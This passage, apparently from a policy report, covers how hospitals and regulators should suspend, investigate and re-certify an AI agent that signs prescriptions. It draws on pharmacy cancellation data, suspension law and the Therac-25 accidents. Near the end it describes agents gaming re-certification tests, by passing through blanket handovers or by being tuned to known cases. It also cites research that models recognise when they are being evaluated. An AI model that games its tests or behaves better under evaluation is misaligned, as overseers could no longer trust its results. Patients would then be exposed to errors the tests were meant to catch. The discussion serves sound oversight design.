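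Some orders will be waiting in a queue when the lockdown starts. A batch of renewals may be scheduled for midnight, or the software may keep retrying a message that failed to send. Staff should freeze the queue before clinicians start rewriting orders. Otherwise a doctor might replace an anticoagulant order by hand, the software might send the original an hour later, and the patient could get both. Holding the queued orders is better than deleting them, because some patients need those drugs and investigators need to see what the agent was about to do.

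### Keeping the evidence

Investigators can't replay a fault if someone has updated the agent in the meantime. Before anyone attempts a repair, staff should save a copy of:

- the agent's logs, including the results its tools returned at the time
- the exact version of the model and its settings
- its instructions, tools and list of permitted drugs
- anything it stored in memory between tasks

The results the agent saw matter because a patient's record changes. By the time an investigator looks, the new creatinine value may be at the top of the list, making the agent's choice look inexplicable. The agent's stored memory also matters. Syed and colleagues warn that it can carry bad information from one session into the next, so an agent that restarts with the same memory may repeat the fault.

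Doctronic has agreed to log every decision point and make the logs available for review. It also promises in its proposal to keep patient data only as long as continuity of care and quality assurance require. These commitments could conflict if routine deletion ran during an investigation, so a lockdown should suspend automatic deletion.

### What to do with open orders

At the same time, named clinicians have to take over the agent's patients. Each kind of open order needs a different response:

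| State of the order | What staff should do | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted, not signed | Check the patient's record, then write a new order or delete the draft | Signing the whole pile to clear it |
| Signed, drug not yet dispensed | Hold it and check the most urgent first | Cancelling every order, including the correct ones |
| Dispensed | If the order is wrong, phone the patient and explain what to take instead | Sending a message that only says "stop" |
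| Recurring, such as refills or daily hospital doses | Check it before the next dose and give it a new responsible clinician | Letting it run because nobody owns it |
| Running as an infusion | Check the drug, rate and patient at the bedside at once | Stopping the pump automatically |
| Test pending | Send the result to a named clinician | Letting the result go to the agent |

Infusions need the most urgent attention and are the least suitable for an automatic rule, so someone at the bedside has to decide whether to stop them. If an agent has set an insulin infusion ten times too high, a nurse needs to stop it within minutes. But a patient in septic shock may depend on a steady infusion of noradrenaline, which keeps their blood pressure up, and could die if software stopped the pump.

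Pending tests are easy to overlook because they look harmless. A blood culture, which checks for bacteria in the blood, can take two days to turn positive. If the laboratory sends the result to the agent that ordered the test, the agent will no longer be able to act on it.

A lockdown also prevents orders the agent was going to place later. Suppose it started a patient on furosemide on Monday and planned to order a potassium test on Friday. After a lockdown on Wednesday, the furosemide continues but nobody orders the test. A search for open orders won't find the test, because it was never ordered. Clinicians therefore need both a list of the agent's orders and a list of its recent patients, with any follow-up each patient is due.

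### Cancelling a prescription at the pharmacy

Deleting a prescription from the clinic's record doesn't remove it from the pharmacy's computer. American prescribers can send an electronic cancellation, known as CancelRx, through the same network that carried the prescription. The pharmacy's system looks for the matching prescription and reports whether it could cancel it. When a cancellation fails, the usual reason is that the patient already has the drug, but the match can also fail if the patient has moved the prescription to another pharmacy.

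Sending cancellations electronically through CancelRx works much better than relying on staff to phone. Watterson and colleagues (2021) studied a health system in Wisconsin before and after it introduced CancelRx. When a clinician discontinued a drug, the pharmacy's software had also stopped it in 34% of cases before the change and 93% afterwards. Independent pharmacies may do worse than those in a single health system. Even at 93%, a company that cancelled 2,000 faulty prescriptions would leave 140 of them active, so someone has to follow up every cancellation that isn't clearly confirmed.

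A lockdown can block the cancellation of prescriptions the agent has already sent, because the cancellation may have to come from the account that staff have just disabled. A hospital should check beforehand that a clinician can cancel the agent's prescriptions from a separate account. According to Holland & Knight, Nolla's agreement requires its prescriptions to carry a label identifying them as AI-initiated, so a pharmacy whose software can search for that label could hold all of them without affecting other patients' drugs.

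### The look-back review

A look-back review checks the orders an agent placed before its lockdown to find others with the same fault. It should start from the last date when the hospital can show the fault was absent, such as the day before a model update. Starting from the first known injury is usually too late, because earlier patients may have had the same wrong order without anyone noticing.

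The agent that handles 200,000 renewals a year, for example, can't read results from one laboratory, which 1% of its patients use. If the fault began 90 days ago, the agent has since handled about 49,300 renewals. At two minutes each, checking them all would take more than 1,600 staff hours. If investigators know which laboratory is affected, they can search for its patients and check about 490 renewals in 16 hours, so finding the cause quickly also gets help to patients sooner.

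The investigators may be wrong about the cause, so they should also check a random sample of the other 48,800 renewals. By a common rule of thumb, if *n* random orders contain no faults, the true fault rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. A clean sample of 300 gives a limit of 1%, which still allows for nearly 490 faulty renewals. A clean sample of 3,000 lowers that to about 49 and takes 100 hours to check.

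Reviewers should start with the patients whom the fault could hurt soonest, rather than with the oldest orders. For example, they should review a patient on the wrong dose of an anticoagulant before one with an unnecessary allergy tablet. They also have to check each patient's record for anything the agent failed to order.

In Utah's care pathway pilots, outside auditors see logs without patient names. They can use the logs to find patterns, but only the company can identify which patients to call. Doctronic's agreement also makes it harder for other clinicians to check what the AI did, because it exempts the AI from the usual telehealth duty to create a medical record and make it available to each patient. A family doctor who wants to know what the AI asked before it renewed a drug may have to ask Doctronic.

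### The harm a lockdown can do

Some patients will miss doses because of a lockdown, and some drugs are dangerous to stop suddenly. Doctronic's formulary includes several:

| Drug | What can happen if a regular user suddenly stops |
|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban | A clot or stroke |
| Metoprolol, atenolol, propranolol | Chest pain or a heart attack in people with heart disease |
| Prednisone, hydrocortisone | A dangerous fall in blood pressure, if the body has stopped making enough of its own steroid |
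| Baclofen, for muscle spasms | Hallucinations or seizures |
| Paroxetine, an antidepressant | Dizziness, nausea and anxiety |

Few patients will run out of tablets on the first day. Someone who collected 90 daily tablets 60 days ago has about 30 left, and a clinic can use dispensing records to identify who will run out first. A clinician or pharmacist can usually supply those patients with a few days of tablets, as Utah's emergency refill law allows. That supply should match the last dose a clinician chose, because copying the agent's latest order could prolong an error the agent made.

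A lockdown can overload staff within hours. If an agent places 120 orders an hour and a clinician needs two minutes to check each one, keeping up takes four clinicians. With only one available, the queue grows by 90 orders an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 720 orders are waiting, which is 24 hours of work for one person. Tired clinicians may then start approving orders without reading them, so unsafe orders could still get through.

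Nobody seems to have measured what happens when a hospital suddenly loses an ordering agent. The closest evidence comes from failures of whole record systems. Larsen and colleagues (2018) searched about 80,000 reports of patient safety events and found 76 that involved record downtime. Nearly half concerned laboratory orders and results. In 46% of the 76, staff had no downtime procedure or hadn't followed it. Voluntary reports can't show how often downtime harms patients, but they suggest a written plan is of little use if staff have never practised it. In a 2019 study by some of the same researchers, laboratory results took 62% longer on average during downtime.

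On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later used internet scans to see which hospital services had gone offline. They found disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Of 1,098 affected services, 239 dealt directly with patient care. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days. The study didn't measure how many patients were harmed.

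These outages were worse than a lockdown should be, because during a lockdown the record system still works and doctors can order drugs as they did before they had an agent. A lockdown is more like an outage if the hospital has moved or dismissed the staff who did that work before the agent.

A lockdown blocks an agent within seconds, but finding and correcting its past orders can take weeks. Similarly, CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers one at a time.

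An hour's lockdown of an agent that renews tablet prescriptions should do almost no harm, because hardly anyone needs a renewal that soon, but a week's lockdown could do a great deal of harm if nobody takes over the renewals. A hospital should therefore be quick to start a lockdown and focus most of its planning on what happens after the first few hours.

### One drug class, one hospital or every site

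A lockdown should be large enough to contain the fault, which depends on where the fault is:

| Fault | Smallest lockdown that contains it |
|---|---|
| A wrong dosing rule for anticoagulants | Anticoagulants, at every site that uses the rule |
| One hospital's connection to its laboratory | Orders at that hospital that depend on blood results |
| A model update | Every order at every site that runs the new version |
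| A broken check on which drugs the agent may order | Every order at every site that uses the check |
| A stolen credential | Every system that accepts the credential |

Blocking the agent from ordering one drug class is the least disruptive option, but it relies on a rule that recognises and blocks those drugs. If the fault is in that rule, removing anticoagulants from the permitted list won't stop the agent from ordering them. The hospital then has to block all of the agent's orders.

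At first, staff often won't know where the fault is. Suppose 20 hospitals use the same agent and one of them finds a dangerous order. If locking down the other 19 would delay their orders, it is worthwhile when

s × f × h > d

where s is the chance that the other hospitals share the fault, f is the share of orders it would affect, h is the chance that an affected order causes serious harm, and d is the chance that delaying an order causes serious harm.

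In an invented example, the fault would affect 1% of orders, 2% of those would cause serious harm, and a delay would cause serious harm once in 50,000 orders. The other hospitals should then lock down if the chance that they share the fault is above 10%. This threshold is low because a delayed renewal rarely hurts anyone. Delays would cause serious harm much more often for an agent that orders emergency drugs, so it might be better to keep that agent running at the other hospitals, with a clinician checking each order.

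The delay also becomes more dangerous as the lockdown spreads. If each hospital needs four clinicians to replace the agent, 20 hospitals need 80 at the same time. A company with one small group of doctors covering all its customers could manage a lockdown at one hospital but not at 20. Each hospital that lets an agent sign orders should have its own clinicians ready to take over, and they should practise the takeover while the agent is working properly.

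## Who may suspend an agent, and on what authority

A record system can block an agent within seconds, but someone must have the authority to order the block. The people with legal authority over an agent may not control its access. Utah's AI office can withdraw a company's permission to prescribe, but it can't disable the company's software. A hospital's IT staff can do that, but they may not have the authority to decide when it should be done.

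### Who could order a lockdown

The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| | Information available | Speed | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software | Every order and every broken rule, but not the patient's condition | Seconds | None of its own, but whoever sets its limits may set them too loosely |
| Ward clinician or pharmacist | One patient in detail, but few of the agent's other orders | Minutes | May depend on the agent to get through the day's work, or may resent it |
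| Hospital | Orders, test results and complaints at its own sites | Minutes to hours | Saves money while the agent runs, but may face lawsuits if it harms someone |
| Developer | Logs from every customer, but often not what happened to the patients | Seconds to hours | Loses income and reputation |
| State regulator | Company reports, complaints and audits | Hours to weeks | May want its own pilot to succeed |
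| Federal agency | Reports from the whole country, if it regulates the product | Days to months | Faces political pressure, both to help the industry and to avoid blame |

A pharmacist who stops a tenfold insulin overdose may be the first to know that something is wrong, but can't tell whether the same error has happened elsewhere. The developer can search every customer's logs for the fault, but has the most to lose from finding it. Regulators are usually the last to hear about a fault. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gets monthly reports from companies, and lists fostering innovation and protecting the public among its three objectives. A board of five AI specialists oversees the refill programme, and none of its members is a doctor, according to Perrone.

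No one in the table is both well informed and disinterested, so it makes sense to let several of them start a lockdown and to limit the reach of each one's lockdown. Suppose 20 hospitals use an agent, each has ten pharmacists, and each pharmacist starts one unnecessary lockdown every two years. If a lockdown covers only the pharmacist's own hospital and an on-call doctor lifts it within an hour, each hospital loses the agent for up to five hours a year. If every lockdown covered all 20 hospitals, each would lose it for up to 100 hours a year. The developer should be able to lock down every site, because it can find out whether they share the fault, but no hospital should need the developer's consent to lock down its own.

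This division of powers is a proposal. Existing law offers three models for it, none written for an agent that signs orders.

### Suspending a doctor before the hearing

An American hospital can suspend a doctor's privileges, or permission to treat patients there. This power comes mainly from the hospital's bylaws. The federal Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 protects the hospital from most claims for damages if it meets four conditions, listed in section 11112 as published by the US Government Publishing Office. The hospital must reasonably believe that it is furthering the quality of care, make a reasonable effort to get the facts, give the doctor adequate notice and a hearing or another fair procedure, and reasonably believe that the facts justify the action. Courts presume that the hospital met these conditions unless the doctor proves otherwise.

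The standard procedure is slow. The hospital tells the doctor what it proposes and why, and allows at least 30 days to ask for a hearing. It then gives at least 30 days' notice of the hearing. The doctor can bring a lawyer, cross-examine witnesses and get a written decision with reasons. No hearing officer or panel member appointed by the hospital can be a direct economic competitor of the doctor.

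A hospital can suspend a doctor immediately, and hold the hearing afterwards, if failing to act "may result in an imminent danger to the health of any individual". Even without imminent danger, it can immediately suspend a doctor for up to 14 days while it investigates. Horty Springer (2012), a law firm that advises hospitals, suggests that hospitals struggle to investigate in that time. Investigating an agent could be quicker, because engineers can replay the same case many times in an afternoon.

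Doctors have good reason to want a hearing, because hospitals must report suspensions of more than 30 days to the National Practitioner Data Bank, which other hospitals check before they grant privileges. In *Leal v. Sec'y., US Dept. of Health & Hum. Servs., No. 09-15727* (2010, summarised by FindLaw), a federal appeals court refused to have the report of a doctor's suspension removed. It held that an immediate suspension can be reportable even without imminent danger.

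The act covers doctors, so it gives an agent's developer no right to a hearing. It also gives the hospital no protection if the developer sues for breach of contract. A hospital's contract with the developer should therefore let the hospital lock the agent out whenever it reasonably believes that patients are at risk.

The data bank would be worth copying too. Clinical agents seem to have no equivalent register, so if one hospital locks out an agent, the other 19 may have to rely on the developer to tell them.

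States also suspend businesses before giving them a hearing. Under the Illinois Administrative Code's *Emergency Suspension Orders*, the health department must suspend a freestanding emergency centre that poses an immediate and serious danger, then promptly offer a hearing. Under D.C. Department of Behavioral Health rules, a facility whose licence is suspended has seven business days to request an expedited hearing.

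### Software for prescribing controlled drugs

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has a detailed rule on stopping faulty prescribing software, in eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions* (2010). It applies only to controlled drugs, which Utah's agents may not handle. A clinical agent could prepare a prescription for these drugs, but the rule requires the registered practitioner to sign it personally, using two of the following: something they know (such as a password), a physical device, or a biometric (such as a fingerprint).

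A practitioner must not use the software to sign if any required function is disabled or appears to be working improperly. This applies even if no one has been hurt and no regulator has given an order. If the software company reports a failed audit or a fault that makes the software noncompliant, a practitioner must immediately stop using it for these prescriptions, and a hospital must have its designated staff cut off signing access. Use can resume only after the company has confirmed that the software complies again and the practitioner or hospital has installed all relevant updates.

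The software needs an independent audit before its first use, and another whenever the company changes a relevant function or after two years, whichever comes first. Certification by a DEA-approved organisation can replace the audit. Both check whether the software accurately records, stores and transmits a prescription. An agent could order twice the right dose and still pass if it transmitted that dose accurately, so it would also need a clinical test.

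These reporting deadlines would work badly for an agent. The company must report a failed audit to the DEA within one business day but has up to five business days to warn practitioners. Five business days usually include a weekend, and an agent that places 120 orders an hour would place about 20,000 in those seven days. The people who can stop the software should get the warning at least as soon as the regulator does.

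The rule also requires two people to change who can sign prescriptions. In a doctor's practice, this applies to removing permission as well as granting it. Requiring a second person makes it harder for a thief or a dishonest employee to gain access, but it could delay an emergency lockdown. One person should therefore be able to suspend an agent, but restoring its access should require two.

The DEA keeps the disruption small. If an audit finds that the software mishandles information that only some prescriptions need, only those prescriptions have to stop. DEA's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances (EPCS) Q&A* (2023) also allows practitioners to keep using non-compliant software to prepare and print prescriptions, so patients can still get their drugs.

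### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also makes stopping a duty. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the act as amended in July 2026. Three of its articles matter most for a lockdown, and they apply to AI systems that the act classes as high-risk:

- Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can override its output and halt it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar.
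- Article 20 requires a developer with reason to think that its system breaks the act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately, as appropriate.
- Article 26 requires a hospital to suspend a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may pose an unacceptable risk to health. The hospital must also inform the developer and the authorities without undue delay.

Article 26 also requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A ward pharmacist who has to ask three managers before stopping an agent would hardly have that authority. But a company that runs its own agent, as Doctronic does, is both the developer and the user, so it has the duty to suspend the agent and loses money when it does.

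None of these duties applies to a prescribing agent yet. The amendments moved the start date for many stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An agent that chooses drugs would most likely count as a medical device, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI in regulated products. Meanwhile, Europe's medical device rules already require manufacturers to correct, withdraw or recall products that break them.

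The EU could also narrow these duties before they take effect. The amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, let the European Commission limit Articles 14 and 20 where product law protects people at least as well. The Commission cannot limit Article 26 this way, so a hospital would keep its duty to suspend an agent. However, LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes a separate Commission proposal to move medical devices to Section B of the act's Annex I, to which Article 26 does not apply under the amended text. If that proposal became law, a hospital's duty to suspend a dangerous agent would have to come from the device rules.

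### What American regulators can do now

Utah has the broadest power over the agents in its pilots. Under Utah Code, the state's AI office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and the agreement gives the company no property right or licence. The act doesn't require a hearing first. The office had this power in April when it refused the medical board's request to suspend Doctronic, so in practice suspension depends on when the office is willing to act. The office must also audit each company regularly, which can reveal problems the company hasn't reported.

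The FDA hasn't decided whether it is responsible for these agents, although it would be the obvious national authority. In January 2026 it declined to take a position on Utah's pilot and called the matter outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. In July a spokesperson told Perrone that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot.

Some legal scholars think Utah's pilots already need the FDA's permission. Sara Gerke, Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh ask whether Doctronic's system is a medical device and whether federal drug law lets an AI prescribe, in a paper described in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*. Bressman argues that Utah's use meets the definition of a device in the FDA's guidance.

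That guidance makes it hard for an agent that signs orders to qualify for the decision-support exemption from regulation. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exemption covers software that lets a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. An agent that sends a prescription before anyone reads it does not allow that review.

The FDA has cleared a much narrower product, software from the start-up UpDoc for managing insulin in type 2 diabetes. UpDoc announced the clearance in June. The software uses language models to talk to patients but works within preset clinical limits, according to Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026). Clinicians supervise it, so the clearance is not a precedent for unreviewed prescribing.

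In August the agency published a discussion paper that brings ordering agents closer to what it regulates. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, describes a grid that rates software by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without supervision ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The software would act alone in both cases, so the ranking differs only because of the harm a mistake could do.

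The paper changes no rules. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes it as a request for early feedback and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could take months or years. In November, Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reported that the agency had received hundreds of comments.

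In the paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That trade is reasonable only if someone can suspend the product quickly when the monitoring finds a problem.

If the FDA treats an agent as a device, section 518(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act already lets it order the company to stop distributing the agent and to tell hospitals to stop using it. The FDA must first find a reasonable probability that the agent would cause serious harm or death. The company gets an informal hearing within ten days after the order. This process suits a fault that affects the whole country.

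### Bills on AI prescribers

A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA approved it. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025), and by April 2026 it had not left committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. The bill has no procedure for suspending an AI prescriber, but either the state or the FDA could presumably end an agent's right to prescribe by withdrawing its approval, since the bill requires both.

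Some state lawmakers want to license AI directly. Perrone reported bills in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI. Texas and Wyoming, like Utah, are waiving rules for AI.

Licensing could raise standards, which is why Bressman supports it, but it could also make an agent harder to stop. American courts generally treat a professional licence as property that the state can't take away without a fair procedure. A company with a licence might therefore have hearing rights that a company in Utah's pilots lacks. A licensing law should include an explicit power of emergency suspension, to avoid a dispute over that power after a patient is hurt.

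### Suspend first, hear later

The case for locking out an agent before its developer has had a hearing rests on the premises that the danger is imminent, that wrongly suspending an agent does less harm than wrongly delaying a suspension, and that an agent has no livelihood to protect.

Whether danger is imminent depends on the fault. An agent that orders ten times the right dose of insulin could kill someone within hours. An agent that keeps renewing loratadine for people who no longer need it puts nobody in imminent danger, so the hospital can give the developer a few days to fix it. An agent that orders methotrexate daily instead of weekly is harder to classify, because serious harm takes several days to develop but the agent may put new patients at risk every hour. To protect patients, the hospital should act if waiting would expose more people to serious harm, even if that harm develops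 slowly.

Hospitals have another reason to interpret "imminent" broadly, since they often don't know at first which orders a fault affects. Developers can fairly object that any error might then count as an emergency. Their best protection is probably a contract that defines a significant deviation, because a hearing before every lockdown would leave the agent running in the meantime.

An agent's speed makes delay expensive. A doctor who signs 40 orders a day signs 1,200 in the 30 days before a hearing, while an agent that places 120 an hour places 86,400. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the 20 hospitals, that a real fault would affect 1% of orders, that 2% of those would cause serious harm, and that delaying an order causes serious harm once in 50,000 orders:

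| Over 30 days | The fault is real | There is no fault |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps running | About 17 patients seriously harmed | None |
| The agent is locked out | About 2 | About 2 |

Suspending an agent before the hearing does less harm than waiting for it if the chance of a real fault is above 10%. But a wrong suspension still harms about two patients, so patients need a quick hearing as much as the developer does.

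During a lockdown, the hospital pays for extra staff, and the developer loses income and perhaps other customers. More seriously, developers may report fewer problems to avoid a lockdown. Under Utah's rule for agents that start treatment, the company's own report of a severe adverse event can trigger a pause, so a company that reports honestly can lose business it would have kept by staying silent. Penalties for late reporting would help, as would letting pharmacists and patients report directly to whoever can order a lockdown.

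The third premise is true of the software, which has no livelihood to lose, but its developers do have livelihoods, and a small company with one product might not survive a long suspension. A wrong lockdown can also damage the reputation of the doctor whose name is on the prescriptions. But the law already allows people to be suspended from their livelihoods before a full hearing. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that New York could suspend a horse trainer's licence this way, but held that the trainer was entitled to a prompt hearing afterwards. The argument for suspending first therefore doesn't need the third premise. An agent's lack of a livelihood matters more after the lockdown, when it justifies requiring the developer to prove the agent safe rather than the hospital to prove it dangerous.

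A reasonable timetable might borrow from the rules for doctors. Within a day, a senior clinician who didn't start the lockdown would confirm it, narrow it or lift it. Within 14 days, a panel would hear from the developer and decide whether the evidence supports keeping the agent locked out. Nobody on the panel would work for the developer or a competitor, or have a budget that depends on the savings the agent produces.

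## What re-certification should require before access returns

In July 1985, a Therac-25 radiation machine in Hamilton, Ontario, gave a cancer patient a massive overdose while its screen showed "no dose". Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the machine, which could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam about 100 times stronger than electron treatment did. A turntable positioned the equipment that made each beam safe, and the machine relied largely on software to check the turntable's position.

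*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault. They suspected one of the small switches that sense the turntable's position, redesigned that part of the system and told clinics to return to normal use. The company wrote that the change had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000.

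Therac-25 machines then overdosed four more people, three of whom died of their injuries. In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn. The hospital's staff ruled out the machine, partly because of AECL's claim about the repair. In March 1986, a machine in Tyler, Texas, overdosed a man. The clinic took the machine out of service the next day, and AECL's engineers tested it for a day without finding the fault. They suggested an electrical problem, which an outside firm ruled out. The clinic put the machine back into use on 7 April, and it overdosed another patient on 11 April.

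The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault. She had typed "x" for X-ray and quickly corrected it to "e" for electron. A fast correction could leave parts of the machine set for different treatments. AECL's engineer couldn't reproduce the fault until Hager told him to type faster.

After this discovery, a different software fault in the machine overdosed another patient in Yakima in January 1987, and the patient died in April, according to the University of Washington's *Software Can Kill*. The FDA then had AECL tell clinics to stop routine use, and they did not resume it until August.

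### What re-certification decides

Re-certification is a new, independent decision that a locked-down agent may place orders again, within a stated scope. It is separate from the developer's bug fix, which may not correct the fault that caused the harm. For example, AECL's first repair to the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine corrected a real weakness, but probably not the one that had injured the patient.

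Re-certification differs from first approval. The agent has already passed one set of tests with the fault in place, so passing them again would prove little. But the examiner now has a real incident to study and a log of everything the agent ordered.

No settled standard seems to exist for re-certifying an ordering agent, so the requirements here are proposals. A few have precedents. For example, the federal rule on software for prescribing controlled drugs requires the company to confirm that the software complies again before anyone uses it to sign prescriptions. Syed and colleagues propose checkpoints for AI agents in general, and an agent that fails one returns to the previous phase of development.

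Some lockdowns will turn out to be false alarms. If a senior clinician finds within a day that the agent did nothing wrong, the hospital can lift the lockdown without re-certifying anything.

### The cause, the past orders and the exact version

Before testing a repaired agent, investigators should be able to reproduce the fault in the old version. In the enoxaparin example, engineers might blame a laboratory tool that lists the oldest results first. If they are right, the old version should order the double dose when the oldest result is listed first and the correct dose when the newest is. If it orders the double dose in both cases, the listing order is a weakness but not the cause of the error.

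Some faults appear only occasionally because a language model's output varies. If an agent makes an error once in 500 runs, engineers need about 1,500 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They can run these overnight in a copy of the record system. The copy has to match the conditions when the error occurred, including slow responses and missing results, because a fault may depend on timing, as it did in Tyler.

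Sometimes nobody will find the cause. The hospital could keep the agent locked out permanently, but a better option may be a safeguard that prevents the harm whatever the cause. The FDA eventually took this approach with the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner report that the agency required a hardware lock on the turntable and wanted independent protection against an overdose. The final changes included a circuit that shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse. An FDA official wrote that the agency couldn't be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results.

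The older Therac-20 had a version of the Tyler fault too, but its separate protective circuits kept the beam off, so the fault only blew fuses. The equivalent for an ordering agent is a hard stop that runs outside the agent's own software. Safeguards that look separate can still share a weakness. *The Therac-25*, Leveson's 30-year retrospective, notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

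Investigators should also finish the look-back review, at least for the class of drugs for which access would return. The review protects earlier patients and tests the explanation of the fault. If investigators attribute the fault to one laboratory's results but find the same wrong dose in patients whose tests went to another laboratory, their explanation is incomplete.

The developer then has to record the repaired agent in as much detail as staff saved for the faulty one, including its tools, permissions and memory. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's August discussion paper lists other parts of a generative AI device that can change, such as its prompts, information retrieval, guardrails, user interface and the logic that connects its parts. If the developer changes any of these after the tests, the hospital will be switching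 on a version of the agent that nobody has tested.

### Replaying the incident and testing new cases

A repair can correct one patient's dose without correcting the general fault. The examiner should therefore replay the incident with variations. For the 82-year-old woman on enoxaparin, these might include:

- a current creatinine result that arrives late, or from another hospital
- two results from the same day that disagree
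- a result in micromoles per litre, the unit that many countries use
- no recent result at all, which should make the agent ask for a test
- a different drug that also leaves the body through the kidneys

The examiner should run each variation several times.

The examiner should also test the agent on cases that are new to both the agent and its developer, with a separate set for each class of high-risk drug the agent would be allowed to order. Once the developer has seen a case, the examiner should stop using it, because the developer could adjust the agent to pass that case without improving how it handles others. Some cases should require the agent to start a treatment or order a test, so that it can't pass by doing nothing.

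Test cases should include odd and hurried requests as well as tidy ones. A physicist in Chicago found the Therac-20 fault after noticing that fuses blew whenever a new class of students used the machine. The students made mistakes that experienced operators did not, so they tested the software more thoroughly.

An agent that hands every case to a clinician would pass any safety test but be useless. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires companies to treat a handover as the tool working correctly, and says its agreements give them no incentive to make fewer. An examiner can likewise count appropriate handovers as correct and report their number separately.

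Hard stops need a different kind of test. They follow fixed rules, so a few well-chosen cases can cover each one. If a rule blocks apixaban unless the record contains a recent kidney result, testers should try a recent result, one that is slightly too old and no result. They should also send some forbidden orders directly to the record system, because an agent that is working properly might never attempt one, which would leave the rule untested. The hospital should also practise a lockdown to confirm that it still blocks every credential the agent uses.

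### How many cases are enough?

The 3 ÷ *n* rule of thumb for look-back reviews also works for tests. If an agent makes no severe errors in *n* independent cases, the exact upper limit on its severe-error rate, at 95% confidence, is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an agent makes no severe errors in 250 test cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its severe error rate is about 1.2%, or one in 83 orders. An agent that makes a severe error in one order in 200 would still pass this test about 29% of the time. The clinic in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients with the Therac-25 over two years before its first serious accident with the machine.

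| Severe-error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no severe errors |
|---|---|
| 1.2% | 250 |
| 1 in 550, the rate in English general practice | About 1,650 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

If one severe error occurs, ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 4,700 cases in total instead of 3,000. The plan should state in advance whether the examiner may extend the test this way, because a developer who can always ask for more cases may eventually pass by chance.

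A strict test also fails some good agents. An agent with a true severe-error rate of 1 in 2,000, half what a 0.1% limit allows, would complete 3,000 cases without a severe error only about 22% of the time. An agent with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would do so about 74% of the time.

These figures apply to each drug class separately. If only five of the 250 cases involve anticoagulants and the agent gets all five right, its severe-error rate for anticoagulants could still be as high as 45%.

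The cases must also be independent, and variations on the same patient are not. A standard correction from survey statistics is:

effective number of cases = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

where *n* is the total number of cases, *m* is the number of variations on each patient and *r* measures how alike the results for one patient are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose testers make 100 variations on each of 30 patients, and *r* is 0.5. Their 3,000 cases are then worth about 59 independent ones, and a perfect score rules out only rates above about 5%. Variations are a good way to test a repair, but a poor way to estimate how often the agent makes errors in general.

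All this assumes that reviewers notice every severe error. If they notice only half, a clean run of 3,000 cases rules out rates above about 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

An agreement rate raises other problems. Legion's first threshold in Utah, for example, allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. The chance of passing depends on the agent's long-run agreement with reviewers:

| Long-run agreement | Chance of passing in one attempt | Chance of passing at least once in five attempts |
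|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2.7% | 13% |
| 97% | 13% | 50% |
| 98% | 44% | 94% |
| 99% | 89% | Almost 100% |

At this threshold, a 96% agent rarely passes on its first attempt, but a 98% agent also fails more often than not. Repeated attempts make the threshold much less effective, because a 97% agent that never improves has an even chance of passing at least one of five tests. The examiner should therefore limit the number of attempts, require the developer to explain what changed between them, and publish the failures along with the pass.

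### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also behave better in a test than it does with patients if it can tell the two apart. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means that given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

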